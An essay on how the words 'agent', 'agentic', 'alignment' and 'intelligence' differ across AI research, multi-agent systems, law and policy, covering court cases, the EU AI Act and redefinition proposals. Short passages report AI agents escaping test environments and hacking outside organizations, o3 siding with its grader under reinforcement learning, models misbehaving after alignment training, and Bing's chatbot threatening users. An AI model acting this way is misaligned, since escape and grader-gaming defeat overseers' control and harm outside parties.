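For LLM agents, the choice of search phrase can double the number of papers found. The growth is too large for wording alone to explain, but the counts partly measure how popular the labels are. A 1998 paper on autonomous software that negotiates for its owner would not count as "agentic AI", and it would count in the top row only if it mentioned a communication language.

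### Two conference papers about "agents"

The two papers Bent uses as a leading example of confusion both appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. The medical paper is *MDAgents: An adaptive collaboration of LLMs for medical decision-making*, and the reinforcement learning paper is *GUIDE: Real-time human-shaped agents*. "Human-shaped" means that people's feedback shaped the agents' behavior.

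A search of the conference for "agents" would return both. The first paper's meaning is clear from its title, and a reader should be able to work out the second's from its abstract in under a minute. The pair is good evidence that the word lowers precision, but each irrelevant result takes little time to rule out.

Bent's stronger complaint is that several benchmarks for AI agents measure different abilities without fully defining an agent, so a reader who compares their results may be comparing different things. This would be what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Bent refers to the "documented costs" of ambiguity, but the paper's examples are mostly of conflicting definitions. It doesn't describe a failed replication or a search that missed something because of the word "agent".

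### Are LLM researchers solving old problems again?

In three papers, specialists in multi-agent systems make a more serious charge, that people who build LLM agents are repeating decades-old work from that field (Botti; Bădică and colleagues; La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*).

One of Botti's examples is a smart home that IBM used to illustrate "agentic AI". The system receives a general goal, saving energy, and coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. Botti also cites the popular design in which a planning agent creates other agents to carry out parts of a task and report back. Multi-agent researchers had long studied such hierarchies and ways to divide up the work. In the Contract Net protocol, for instance, an agent breaks up a task and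 outsources the parts to others.

La Malfa and colleagues concentrate on timing. When one agent sends data to another at unpredictable moments, new data may arrive before the receiver has finished with the last batch, which can cause an error. The standard solutions are to store the new data or tell the sender to wait. But most LLM agents take turns or run in parallel without interacting, so their designers avoid the problem instead of solving it. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works on LLM agents that explicitly model or discuss agents working on independent schedules. They compare this with a list of more than 1,400 papers on LLM agents, though they don't report checking every paper on it.

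They also looked at more than 60 papers that mention "emergent" behavior, meaning behavior that appears only when agents interact. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it, while most described the most striking things the agents did.

All three papers discuss how agents exchange messages. Bădică and colleagues imagine a buyer's program asking a shop's program for the price of item 66A. In FIPA's message language, the message would carry the label "request" to identify its purpose. An LLM agent might just write, "Find out how much item 66A costs!" Plain language can be ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues give the example "A car is coming", which might be information or a warning to get out of the road.

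However, the old solution required both programs to use the same formal vocabulary, and they handled anything new poorly. Bădică and colleagues describe FIPA's standards as a failed attempt, and think LLM developers are building "a new kind of wheel" rather than reinventing the old one.

They also show that a resemblance can mislead. Older multi-agent systems had "artifacts", such as a shared document that one agent could lock while editing it. These look like the tools that LLM agents use, but an artifact keeps a lasting state that every agent can observe, while a tool is often just a function that an agent calls. Treating the two as the same would be a jingle, this time made by someone trying to connect the two fields.

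### Vocabulary or lack of interest?

Many LLM researchers call their work "multi-agent systems", and anyone who searches for that phrase will find decades of older papers. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, already described multi-agent systems as an established area of research, which suggests that LLM researchers could find the older work.

Some researchers know the older work but make little use of it. In *Nexus*, Sami, Islam and colleagues (2025) present a framework for building teams of LLM agents. They cite Wooldridge and Jennings among the founders of the field, but write that recent LLM work has developed largely in parallel with traditional research, or even independently of it. They think this is because developers adopted language models as a practical way to connect agents, not as an extension of earlier methods.

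*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) deliberately borrows only the older field's concepts, which it uses to label the parts of a system. It leaves out the theorems those concepts were meant to support because researchers can measure how an LLM system behaves when it runs, but can't prove in advance what it will do.

La Malfa and colleagues complain that large companies' agent frameworks cite only machine learning research. A reference list can't show whether the developers failed to find the older work, ignored it, or read it and decided they didn't need it. The paper fairly reports the opposing view that a central program directing the agents is enough for most practical purposes. If that is right, a developer might reasonably skip the literature on agents that run on independent schedules.

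Vocabulary is a more plausible cause of missed research in the case of "agentic" and "multiagentic". Botti worries that newcomers will take these for new ideas and overlook decades of research. A developer who searched only for "multiagentic AI" would find almost nothing from the 1990s. But Botti doesn't give an example of this happening, and most writing about agentic AI also uses the word "agent", which readers can search for to find the older work.

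Separate communities and a lack of interest therefore seem to explain more of the neglect than vocabulary does, but the evidence is indirect. None of the three critiques measures how much work LLM researchers have repeated, or how much of it better search terms would have prevented. Persuasive evidence that vocabulary was to blame would be a case in which a team looked for a solution, missed it because it had another name, and built something worse.

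The critics have at least reached their intended audience. La Malfa and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS in 2025, a year after the two papers in Bent's example appeared there.

### Measuring field-specific meanings

In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019, covering 293 subfields, to identify both obviously technical words and common words that have special meanings in particular subfields.

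To separate a word's meanings, they had a language model suggest substitutes for it in each sentence, and then grouped the substitutes that tended to appear together. For "bias", the top substitute was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. They then scored how closely each meaning was tied to a subfield:

score = log(frequency in the subfield ÷ frequency overall) ÷ −log(share of all words that are this meaning in this subfield)

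A score of 1 means the meaning and the subfield always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose a meaning accounts for 1 in 1,000 words in a subfield but 1 in 10,000 overall, and the subfield supplies 1% of all words. Then 1 word in 100,000 is this meaning in this subfield, and the score, using base-10 logarithms, is log(10) ÷ 5 = 0.2. Lucy and colleagues usually counted a meaning as specific to a subfield if its score was above 0.1 and above the score for the word as a whole.

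They then asked whether abstracts with more field-specific meanings had less influence on other subfields. Their measure of influence rises when more subfields cite a paper, when the citations are spread more evenly among them, and when those subfields are less alike. Such abstracts had less influence in computer science, psychology and business. The relationship was not significant in economics and sociology, and it was positive in philosophy. The pattern was more consistent for technical words, which were associated with less influence in all 19 of the broad fields studied.

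In computer science, abstracts that used more field-specific meanings also received more citations overall. This fits the idea that field-specific meanings help insiders and put off outsiders. But a paper on a narrow topic may use more of them and also interest fewer outsiders, so Lucy and colleagues don't claim that the words caused the difference.

The study's analysis of influence includes only abstracts that at least two subfields cited, so it leaves out the worst cases of lost papers, those that no other subfield ever found. Its listed examples of words include "bias", "kernel" and "power", but not "agent", "alignment" or "intelligence". We therefore can't use it to work out how many papers economists and AI researchers miss because they use "agent" differently. The result for economics is a reason not to assume that the number is large, because economists often give common words special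 meanings.

### Gaps in the critics' own histories

The critics' accounts of these terms show how easy it is to miss another field's use of a word. Bent traces "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper on the "actor model", a way of organizing computer programs, and suggests that AI probably borrowed the word from fields like physics and biology. Ross published *The Economic Theory of Agency* that same year, but Bent gives economic agents only one sentence and doesn't discuss principals and their agents or agent-based modeling. Botti's history of "agentic" omits both Milgram and economics.

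These omissions do little harm to the papers' main arguments, which are about AI. They matter more for Bent's recommendation that regulators adopt more precise terms for AI agents, because the lawyers who would apply those terms already use "agent" to mean someone who acts for a principal.

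## What the words do in law and policy

Lawyers noticed the clash between the two main meanings of "agent" long before companies sold LLM agents. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, reports that legal writers had tended to avoid calling software an "agent", because readers might confuse a program with an agent in the common law. Some wrote "electronic device" instead. Canadian and American drafters of electronic commerce laws eventually adopted the term "electronic agent" anyway.

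The drafters knowingly took the risk, so their work is a good first test of how a shared word affects the law. The word may be harmless because a definition or the context settles its meaning. It may instead leave people uncertain about their duties or change the outcome of a case.

### Contracts that nobody has read

A contract traditionally requires a meeting of minds, and Kerr pointed out that a program can't form the necessary intention. If a buyer's software agreed a price with a shop's software overnight, either side might later have claimed there was no contract.

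The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, closes this gap. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or saw the terms.

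The definition doesn't require goals, learning or loyalty, so a script that reorders printer ink whenever the stock falls below five cartridges qualifies. Despite the name "agent", the law mostly treats such software as equipment. The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and add that people are generally responsible for what their tools do.

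These two approaches can give different results when the software makes a mistake. Suppose a buyer asks the software for one pair of shoes and it orders ten. If a human agent had done this, the buyer could usually refuse the other nine pairs unless the shop had good reason to think the agent was authorized to buy them. If the software is only a tool, the buyer is more likely to have to pay, because the order came from equipment the buyer chose to use.

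Kerr wanted to borrow from agency law deliberately. A human agent has to consent to the role, which software can't do. But Kerr argued that disputes over online contracts are between the user and the other party to the sale, so it is enough that the user gave the software authority. Kerr opposed making programs legal persons, because users could then escape their contracts by blaming the program.

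That argument depends on a similarity between two situations, so it would be just as good if programmers had called the software something else. The statutory term does no harm either, because anyone who has to apply it can read the definition.

### What agency law covers and computing leaves out

Desai and Riedl compare the two fields' ideas of an agent in more detail. These are some of the main differences they find:

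| Issue | Agent in law | Agent in computing theory |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the relationship | Both sides consent | Somebody builds the software, and often somebody else runs it |
| Exceeding authority | The agent may have to honor the deal, lose pay or pay damages | No consequences in the standard theory |
| Telling the principal what it learns | A duty that a human can easily neglect | A requirement that software has little room to disobey |
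| Whether outsiders know who the principal is | Helps decide who is bound by a contract | Not part of the theory |
| Loyalty and conflicts of interest | The principal's interests come first | Missing |

For a shopping assistant, the most important difference between the legal and AI meanings of "agent" is loyalty. If its performance measure counts commissions, an assistant that steers a buyer toward expensive shoes is rational in Russell and Norvig's sense. A human agent who did the same for a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty.

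The rules about outsiders show why lawyers can't simply apply agency law to software. If a human agent buys goods without revealing that they are acting for a principal, the agent is responsible for paying. This protects the seller, who had no chance to check whether anyone else could pay, and gives the agent a reason to disclose the principal. Software has no money and doesn't fear a lawsuit, so the rule would achieve neither purpose. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of harms for developers to prevent through training and through the interfaces between programs.

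Their comparison slightly overstates what the fields share. It gives "actor for someone else" as the simple definition of an agent in both, but the definition they quote from Russell and Norvig doesn't mention acting for anybody, and a chess program that plays against itself would satisfy it. This doesn't damage their argument, because they conclude that people shouldn't equate the two kinds of agent.

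They also suggest that the shared word may have misled other lawyers. They write that some legal discussions include calls for society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense", perhaps because computer scientists talk about "software agents". This is some of the best evidence that the word itself has influenced legal thinking, but it isn't conclusive. People could also compare software to human agents because both book trips and buy groceries. Companies can't be sure which duties will apply until courts or legislatures choose between these approaches, but that uncertainty would remain if the products had another name.

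### "Any agent" in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and he argued that Workday was such an agent.

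In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this part of the case continue but dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency", as the law firm Seyfarth explained in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* describes the court's reasoning, which relied on the phrase "any agent" and on an earlier case about delegation. In outline, it was:

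1. Under these laws, an employer's agent can be liable as an employer.
2. A company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates traditional hiring functions to it.
3. Employers allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday.
4. So Workday can be liable if it discriminated.

"Agent" refers to Workday, the company, and not to the software, throughout the judge's argument. The judge also observed that the discrimination laws don't distinguish between delegating work to an "automated agent" and to a live human one. Replacing "automated agent" with "software" there wouldn't weaken the argument, so it doesn't depend on a second meaning of "agent".

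The word "agent" changed the outcome of that ruling, because the claim based on "any agent" survived and the one based on "employment agency" didn't. This effect came from the word's legal meaning and didn't depend on anyone confusing Workday's software with an LLM agent.

The legal meaning of "agent" is open to dispute. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that Congress never defined the word in these laws. The Supreme Court held in an earlier case that undefined terms of this kind carry their common-law meaning. A common-law agent acts under the principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor.

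Chang replies that employers keep the *right* to control the screening, even if they rarely use it. They can end the contract, turn features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. If these powers alone were enough, almost any software supplier would count as an agent, since customers can usually stop using software they dislike. Chang therefore distinguishes companies that take a substantial part in hiring decisions from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring system. This makes the argument more plausible, though a higher court could still decide that "control" requires more.

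Nobody has yet established that Workday discriminated. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let stand those about practices that harm a protected group, whatever the intention. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims, but these concerned the reach of California law and whether the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). In November Workday asked her to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one filing, Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they ...".

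### Two cases that depended on something else

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he claimed it, the airline refused. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Kerr had warned about this way of avoiding liability in 1999.

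The tribunal ruled against Air Canada, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The ambiguity of "agent" did no harm here. Calling the chatbot an agent in the legal sense would have helped the customer rather than the airline, because the law often holds principals responsible for what their agents tell customers.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the shoe example. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under laws against unauthorized access to computers. Perplexity had argued in public that software was turning from a tool into labor, like an employee or an agent, and that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them.

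If this were a legal argument, it could well be equivocation, because it moves from a product that companies call an agent to a person somebody hires. But it didn't decide the matter. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

The important word in the Perplexity ruling was "authorization", and the court had to decide whose authorization counts. Even a human agent can't always rely on the customer's permission. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity might therefore have lost even with full legal agency, and the word "agent" did no harm in its case.

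The case also exposes a weakness in Desai and Riedl's claim that an AI agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation. The claim is true of software that must use an interface the seller provides for other programs. But an assistant that operates the ordinary website as a person would can get much further, at least until the seller blocks it or sues.

### The OECD's comparison of definitions

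The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, has tried to establish what people mean by "AI agent" and "agentic AI". *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares published definitions of the two terms with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data and input. Autonomy was also a standard feature. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment were common but not universal.

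Acting on someone's behalf, which is what matters most in agency law, isn't among the seven elements in the comparison, because it isn't part of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The counts therefore can't show how many of the 18 sources were referring to something like legal agency.

A summary on the OECD's website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, concludes that "AI agent" and "agentic AI" aren't interchangeable. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up complex tasks and work for long periods with little supervision.

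Some companies use "agentic" differently from the OECD. Anthropic applies the word to fixed workflows as well as agents, and LangChain treats it as a matter of degree. A single coding agent that works alone for a day is agentic to both companies but may be only an "AI agent" to the OECD. The disagreement does no harm for now, because the OECD's paper doesn't impose duties on anyone, but a government that copied one of these definitions into a law would need to notice the difference.

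For drafting rules, the paper's four levels of autonomy may be more useful than either term:

| Level | What happens when the assistant finds a pair of shoes |
|---|---|
| None | It recommends them, and only the buyer can place an order |
| Low | It offers to order them and waits for approval |
| Medium | It orders them unless the buyer stops it |
| High | It orders them without involving the buyer |

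A legislature could require approval for purchases above $500, for instance, without deciding whether the assistant is an agent, agentic or neither.

### The EU's choice not to define "agent"

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this deliberate in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, so legislators don't need to update it whenever developers invent a new kind.

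The European Commission takes a similar view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its website. It acknowledges that people use "AI agent" inconsistently, but says two existing definitions are enough. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An agent will usually be an AI system that contains such a model.

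Nannini and colleagues think agents meet every part of the first definition. A provider's obligations then depend mainly on how people use the product. An agent that answers customers' questions usually has to meet transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI. One that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and will face much stricter requirements. Both agents might use the same language model and loop of tools.

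This approach avoids some pointless disputes. If the Act applied only to "agents", a company could argue that its message router isn't covered because it merely follows a workflow. Under the existing definition, the company can't escape the rules by renaming the product.

Critics reply that covering agents isn't the same as regulating them well. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies in principle but find problems in five areas:

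- **Performance:** the Act requires accuracy, but a task such as allocating housing assistance may have no single correct answer.
- **Misuse:** providers of models have to address the risk that criminals will use them, while providers of agents face only general cybersecurity rules.
- **Privacy:** the rules assume that developers collect data before releasing a product, but agents go on collecting it as they work.
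- **Equity:** a required assessment of effects on people's rights leaves out many important uses, including private hiring.
- **Oversight:** high-risk systems must have a way for people to stop them, but stopping an agent won't reverse a payment it has already made.

The missing definition causes none of these problems. With one, a provider would know that its product is an agent, but not how to measure the accuracy of a housing decision. Gardhouse and Oueslati therefore ask for technical standards and official guidance. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven laws and policy documents from four continents, also argues that rules fail to keep up with agentic AI for structural reasons.

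Companies do face uncertainty. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary", and Nannini and colleagues found that its AI Office had published no specific guidance on them by early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior changes in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. A company that sells such an agent needs to know how much change the Act allows, which has little to do with the word "agent".

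The Act's first big test also depends on a different phrase, "placing on the market". Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations. Regulators can restrict or recall models on the EU market, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found experts divided over how those powers apply to a model that its developer hasn't released. One expert explained that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market".

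The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks starts with a model's first large training run. If so, a company could break the Act before releasing anything, although regulators might have fewer ways to respond before a release. Defining "agent" wouldn't settle how the Act applies to unreleased models, since the same question would arise if a person had used one to break into another company.

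### "Alignment" with rules and with human intent

In policy documents, "alignment" often means that one set of rules agrees with another, a sense that doesn't involve a machine's intentions. Nannini and colleagues write, for example, that the OECD's criteria for classifying agentic systems "align closely" with the AI Act's definition. The Act's preamble says that its definition of an AI system should be closely aligned with the work of international organizations.

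Recital 110, also in the preamble, uses "alignment" as AI safety researchers do. It lists risks that international discussions have identified, including problems of control related to "alignment with human intent". In a third use, the word means something developers do during training. An annex to the Act requires providers of the most capable models to document, where applicable, how they adapted the models, "including alignment and fine-tuning".

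| Text in the AI Act | What is aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 12 | A legal definition | Other organizations' work |
| Recital 110 | An AI model's behavior | Human intent |
| Annex XI | A model, through further training | Left open |

The last two could cause trouble if a company described its alignment training in full, as the annex requires, and then suggested that this showed its model was aligned with human intent. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 showed that a model can go through such training and still misbehave. But the word does no harm in context, because the annex requires a description, not a guarantee, and a separate part of the Act requires these providers to assess and reduce serious risks.

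Recital 110 doesn't specify whose intent matters. This vagueness has limited effect, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is a little more precise, since it lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate risks. Christiano's and Russell's definitions of alignment differ in a similar way.

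Legal scholarship can be less careful. Desai and Riedl describe the alignment problem as getting software to do what its *user* wants. In the next sentence, they describe alignment as how well software performs given its *programmer's* specification. A shopping assistant programmed to favor high commissions would meet only the second standard. Their proposal to train assistants in loyalty depends on the first, and most of their discussion makes clear that they want assistants to serve users. A lawmaker who copied only the second description would not protect buyers, because the operator could write the conflict of interest into the specification.

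### Limits on "intelligence"

Laws about AI rarely require anyone to measure intelligence. The AI Act comes close when it defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which resembles the idea of general intelligence. But to identify the models that need the strictest rules, it starts from the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Computation is an imperfect guide to ability, since a better method can produce a more capable model with less of it, but a developer can calculate it without having to define intelligence.

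Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A list of traits could make the ban easier to enforce, because prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that a system exceeds people in virtually every domain.

The drawback is that the listed traits, not the word in the title, then determine what is illegal. If a law of this kind listed the ability to work for a day without supervision, it would cover some coding agents that are far from exceeding people at everything. A voter who supported a ban on superintelligence might be surprised by that. *Reason* magazine made this sort of objection in November 2026, arguing that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

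The bill hasn't become law, so it has changed no outcomes. It is unclear what people are supporting when they back it, though reading the list would remove most of that uncertainty. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would avoid the word "intelligence", but courts would still have to decide how much help from AI a developer could use.

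Companies have also discussed limits of their own. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The yardstick they suggested, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity. (The measure is much older than the company that Amazon sued.)

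Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each word, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then over n words:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A lower number is better. Here are two invented models predicting the same three words:

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Perplexity |
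|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | (2 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 2.5 |

On average, Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words, and Model B's is closer to a choice between two or three.

Perplexity is a reasonable sign of how much a model has learned, because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't measure intelligence in either of the main senses. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and a model can predict the next word of a business plan without being able to run a business. Perplexity is also awkward for comparing models with people. Researchers found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, which nobody would have called superhuman in general.

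Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can produce a much better coding agent without improving the model's predictions of ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could use reinforcement learning to keep adding abilities that the measure wouldn't detect. In the training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, more reinforcement learning also made o3 more inclined to side with its grader, so the limit might encourage training that makes systems harder to trust.

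OpenAI's proposal defines perplexity exactly, but people are likely to mistake a limit on perplexity for a limit on intelligence. If developers adopted the limit, a company could truthfully report that its model complied with it while the model's ability to act in the world kept growing. No such agreement is in force, so the result so far is uncertainty about what a limit should measure.

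## Redefining the words or leaving them alone

OpenAI's proposed limit uses a quantity that developers can calculate instead of the word "intelligence". Others would rather keep the disputed words and give them fixed meanings. Some historians and sociologists of science doubt that researchers need to agree on meanings.

### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent offers a detailed new definition of "agent". To qualify, an AI system must meet three requirements:

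- **Effect on the environment:** its actions make lasting changes that others can observe or measure.
- **Goal-directed behavior:** it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and it adapts to its environment instead of optimizing a fixed target.
- **Awareness of state:** it keeps an updated record of the state of its environment, and retains that record between interactions.

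A system that qualifies then gets a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at the threshold level for complexity of goals but intermediate for coherence over time, because it stores maps and its cleaning history. Bent calls the overall degree "agenticness", to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

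The dimensions could make research easier to compare. Suppose one benchmark tests whether a model can book a flight on an unfamiliar website, and another tests whether a model remembers a customer's preferences for a month. If the researchers named the dimension each one tests, readers would be less likely to treat a high score on one as evidence about the other. Researchers could do this without agreeing on what counts as an agent.

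The minimum requirements are harder to defend, because they exclude several established uses of the word:

| | Lasting effect? | Plans toward a goal? | Keeps a record of state? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schelling household | Yes, by moving | No, it follows a rule | No, it sees only its current neighbors | No |
| Learned policy without memory | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
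| Firm, such as a bakery | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its accounts | Yes, if the definition covered firms |
| LLM coding agent | Yes, it edits files | Yes | Yes, at least during a task | Probably |

Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details, so even the last row is open to argument. An agent that forgets everything when a task ends would fail if "between interactions" means between conversations, but could pass if each tool use counts as an interaction.

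The third row is the most awkward. The can-collecting robot's best policy needs no memory, because the battery level is the only information relevant to its choices. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so a perfect solution to reinforcement learning's basic problem would not count as an "agent" under this definition. The ban on fixed targets could exclude even more, since the reward in reinforcement learning is normally a fixed target. Bent may mean only that a system should adapt its methods. One of the paper's examples is an inventory program that keeps its main goal but changes its approach when storage runs short.

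The paper also applies its requirements inconsistently. It excludes older expert systems partly because they can't learn, although learning isn't one of the requirements. It counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though the vacuum cleaner can't learn either. Researchers who adopted the definition would probably still disagree about borderline cases.

Bent answers several objections. To people who think a broad definition encourages new ideas, Bent replies that "agent" has become so broad that it hinders discussion, and that the dimensions preserve some flexibility. Researchers can add more dimensions if five turn out to be too few. Bent also argues that people can adopt the framework because they find it useful, even if nobody can force a large research community to change its habits.

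That last answer works for the dimensions, which are helpful even if only one benchmark paper reports them. It works less well for the minimum requirements, because if only some researchers adopt them, "agent" will gain another definition.

### Going back to the older terms

Botti wants people to call a single autonomous system an "intelligent agent" and several interacting ones a "multi-agent system", instead of using "agentic AI" and "multiagentic AI". Textbooks, journals and conferences already use the older terms. Authors could add a note that others call the same thing "agentic AI", which would help newcomers find the older research and established researchers find the new systems.

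The older terms also don't depend on a particular technology. As Botti points out, an agent can use a language model, written rules, a policy from reinforcement learning, or a combination. Phrases like "agentic AI agents" are redundant.

However, going back to these terms wouldn't settle what an agent is. Botti uses a thermostat as a simple example of an agent, but also lists initiative and social ability among an agent's key properties, and an ordinary thermostat has neither. Botti also includes "reflex agents", which respond to what they currently perceive and have no memory. Bent's requirements exclude both thermostats and reflex agents, although Bent and Botti both draw on Russell and Norvig and on Wooldridge and Jennings.

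### Saying what the system does

Another option is to drop the disputed word wherever its meaning matters, as Chalmers recommends for verbal disputes. Instead of calling a shopping assistant an agent, its maker could say that it can spend up to $100 without approval, stores the buyer's preferences for a year, and earns its operator a commission. A buyer can understand these statements without knowing how any field defines "agent".

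The same approach works for "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word's several meanings can make disagreements about values look like technical questions. It recommends acknowledging the different ideals openly, including to policymakers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorts alignment research on language into categories such as safety constraints, personalization, and bias and fairness. A paper about personalization could use that word instead of "alignment". Developers who collect ratings often have to be this specific already, as Kirk and colleagues' survey of datasets showed.

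*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) goes further and proposes replacements for 37 terms that people use in governing AI agents, including "memory", "trust" and "values". Its best example is "learning". Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it is reasonable to say that the model learned something in training. But the weights normally stay fixed once people are using the model. Someone who moves from "the model learned this" to "the agent is learning from its conversations with you" has changed what "learn" means. A manager who believed the second statement might correct a mistake once and expect the system never to repeat it. "It saves notes from earlier conversations" would be clearer, if that is what the system does.

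Their opening example is less convincing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft said that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that describing the problem as a statistical shift in the model's output would have made technical remedies easier to see. But one remedy they list, limiting how much text the model works from, is roughly what Microsoft did. They accept that they can't show different words would have led to different decisions.

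Saying what a system does takes more words, and the new words may be ambiguous too. "Autonomous" is an obvious replacement for "agentic", but Wooldridge and Jennings define autonomy differently from Russell and Norvig. Writers also need short labels for titles and search engines. Describing the system is therefore most useful in sentences where a conclusion, a payment or a legal duty depends on the word.

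### Working together without agreeing

People who mean different things by a word can still cooperate. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 to preserve a record of disappearing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changes in the environment drive evolution. The museum also relied on trappers, many of whom mainly wanted money, and on university administrators, who wanted funding and prestige.

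The groups had different maps of California. The collectors' maps showed trails, campsites and good places to find animals, while the biologists' maps divided the state into "life zones". But the outline of the state was the same on both. Star and Griesemer use the term "boundary object" for something that each group can adapt to its own needs but that keeps a common identity across all of them. The museum's specimens were boundary objects too, since a trapper could regard a bobcat skin as merchandise and Grinnell could use it as evidence about evolution.

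The museum could tolerate different meanings partly because it was strict about procedures. Grinnell had collectors record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. They had to follow his method, but they didn't have to understand his theory or believe it. Trappers were harder to persuade. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop them from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls.

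Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!"), observes that later writers who use the concept of a boundary object have often concentrated on flexible meanings, which are only one of its three parts. The other two concern how groups organize their work and how they move between loose and more precise uses of the object. "Alignment" therefore isn't a boundary object just because different groups interpret it differently.

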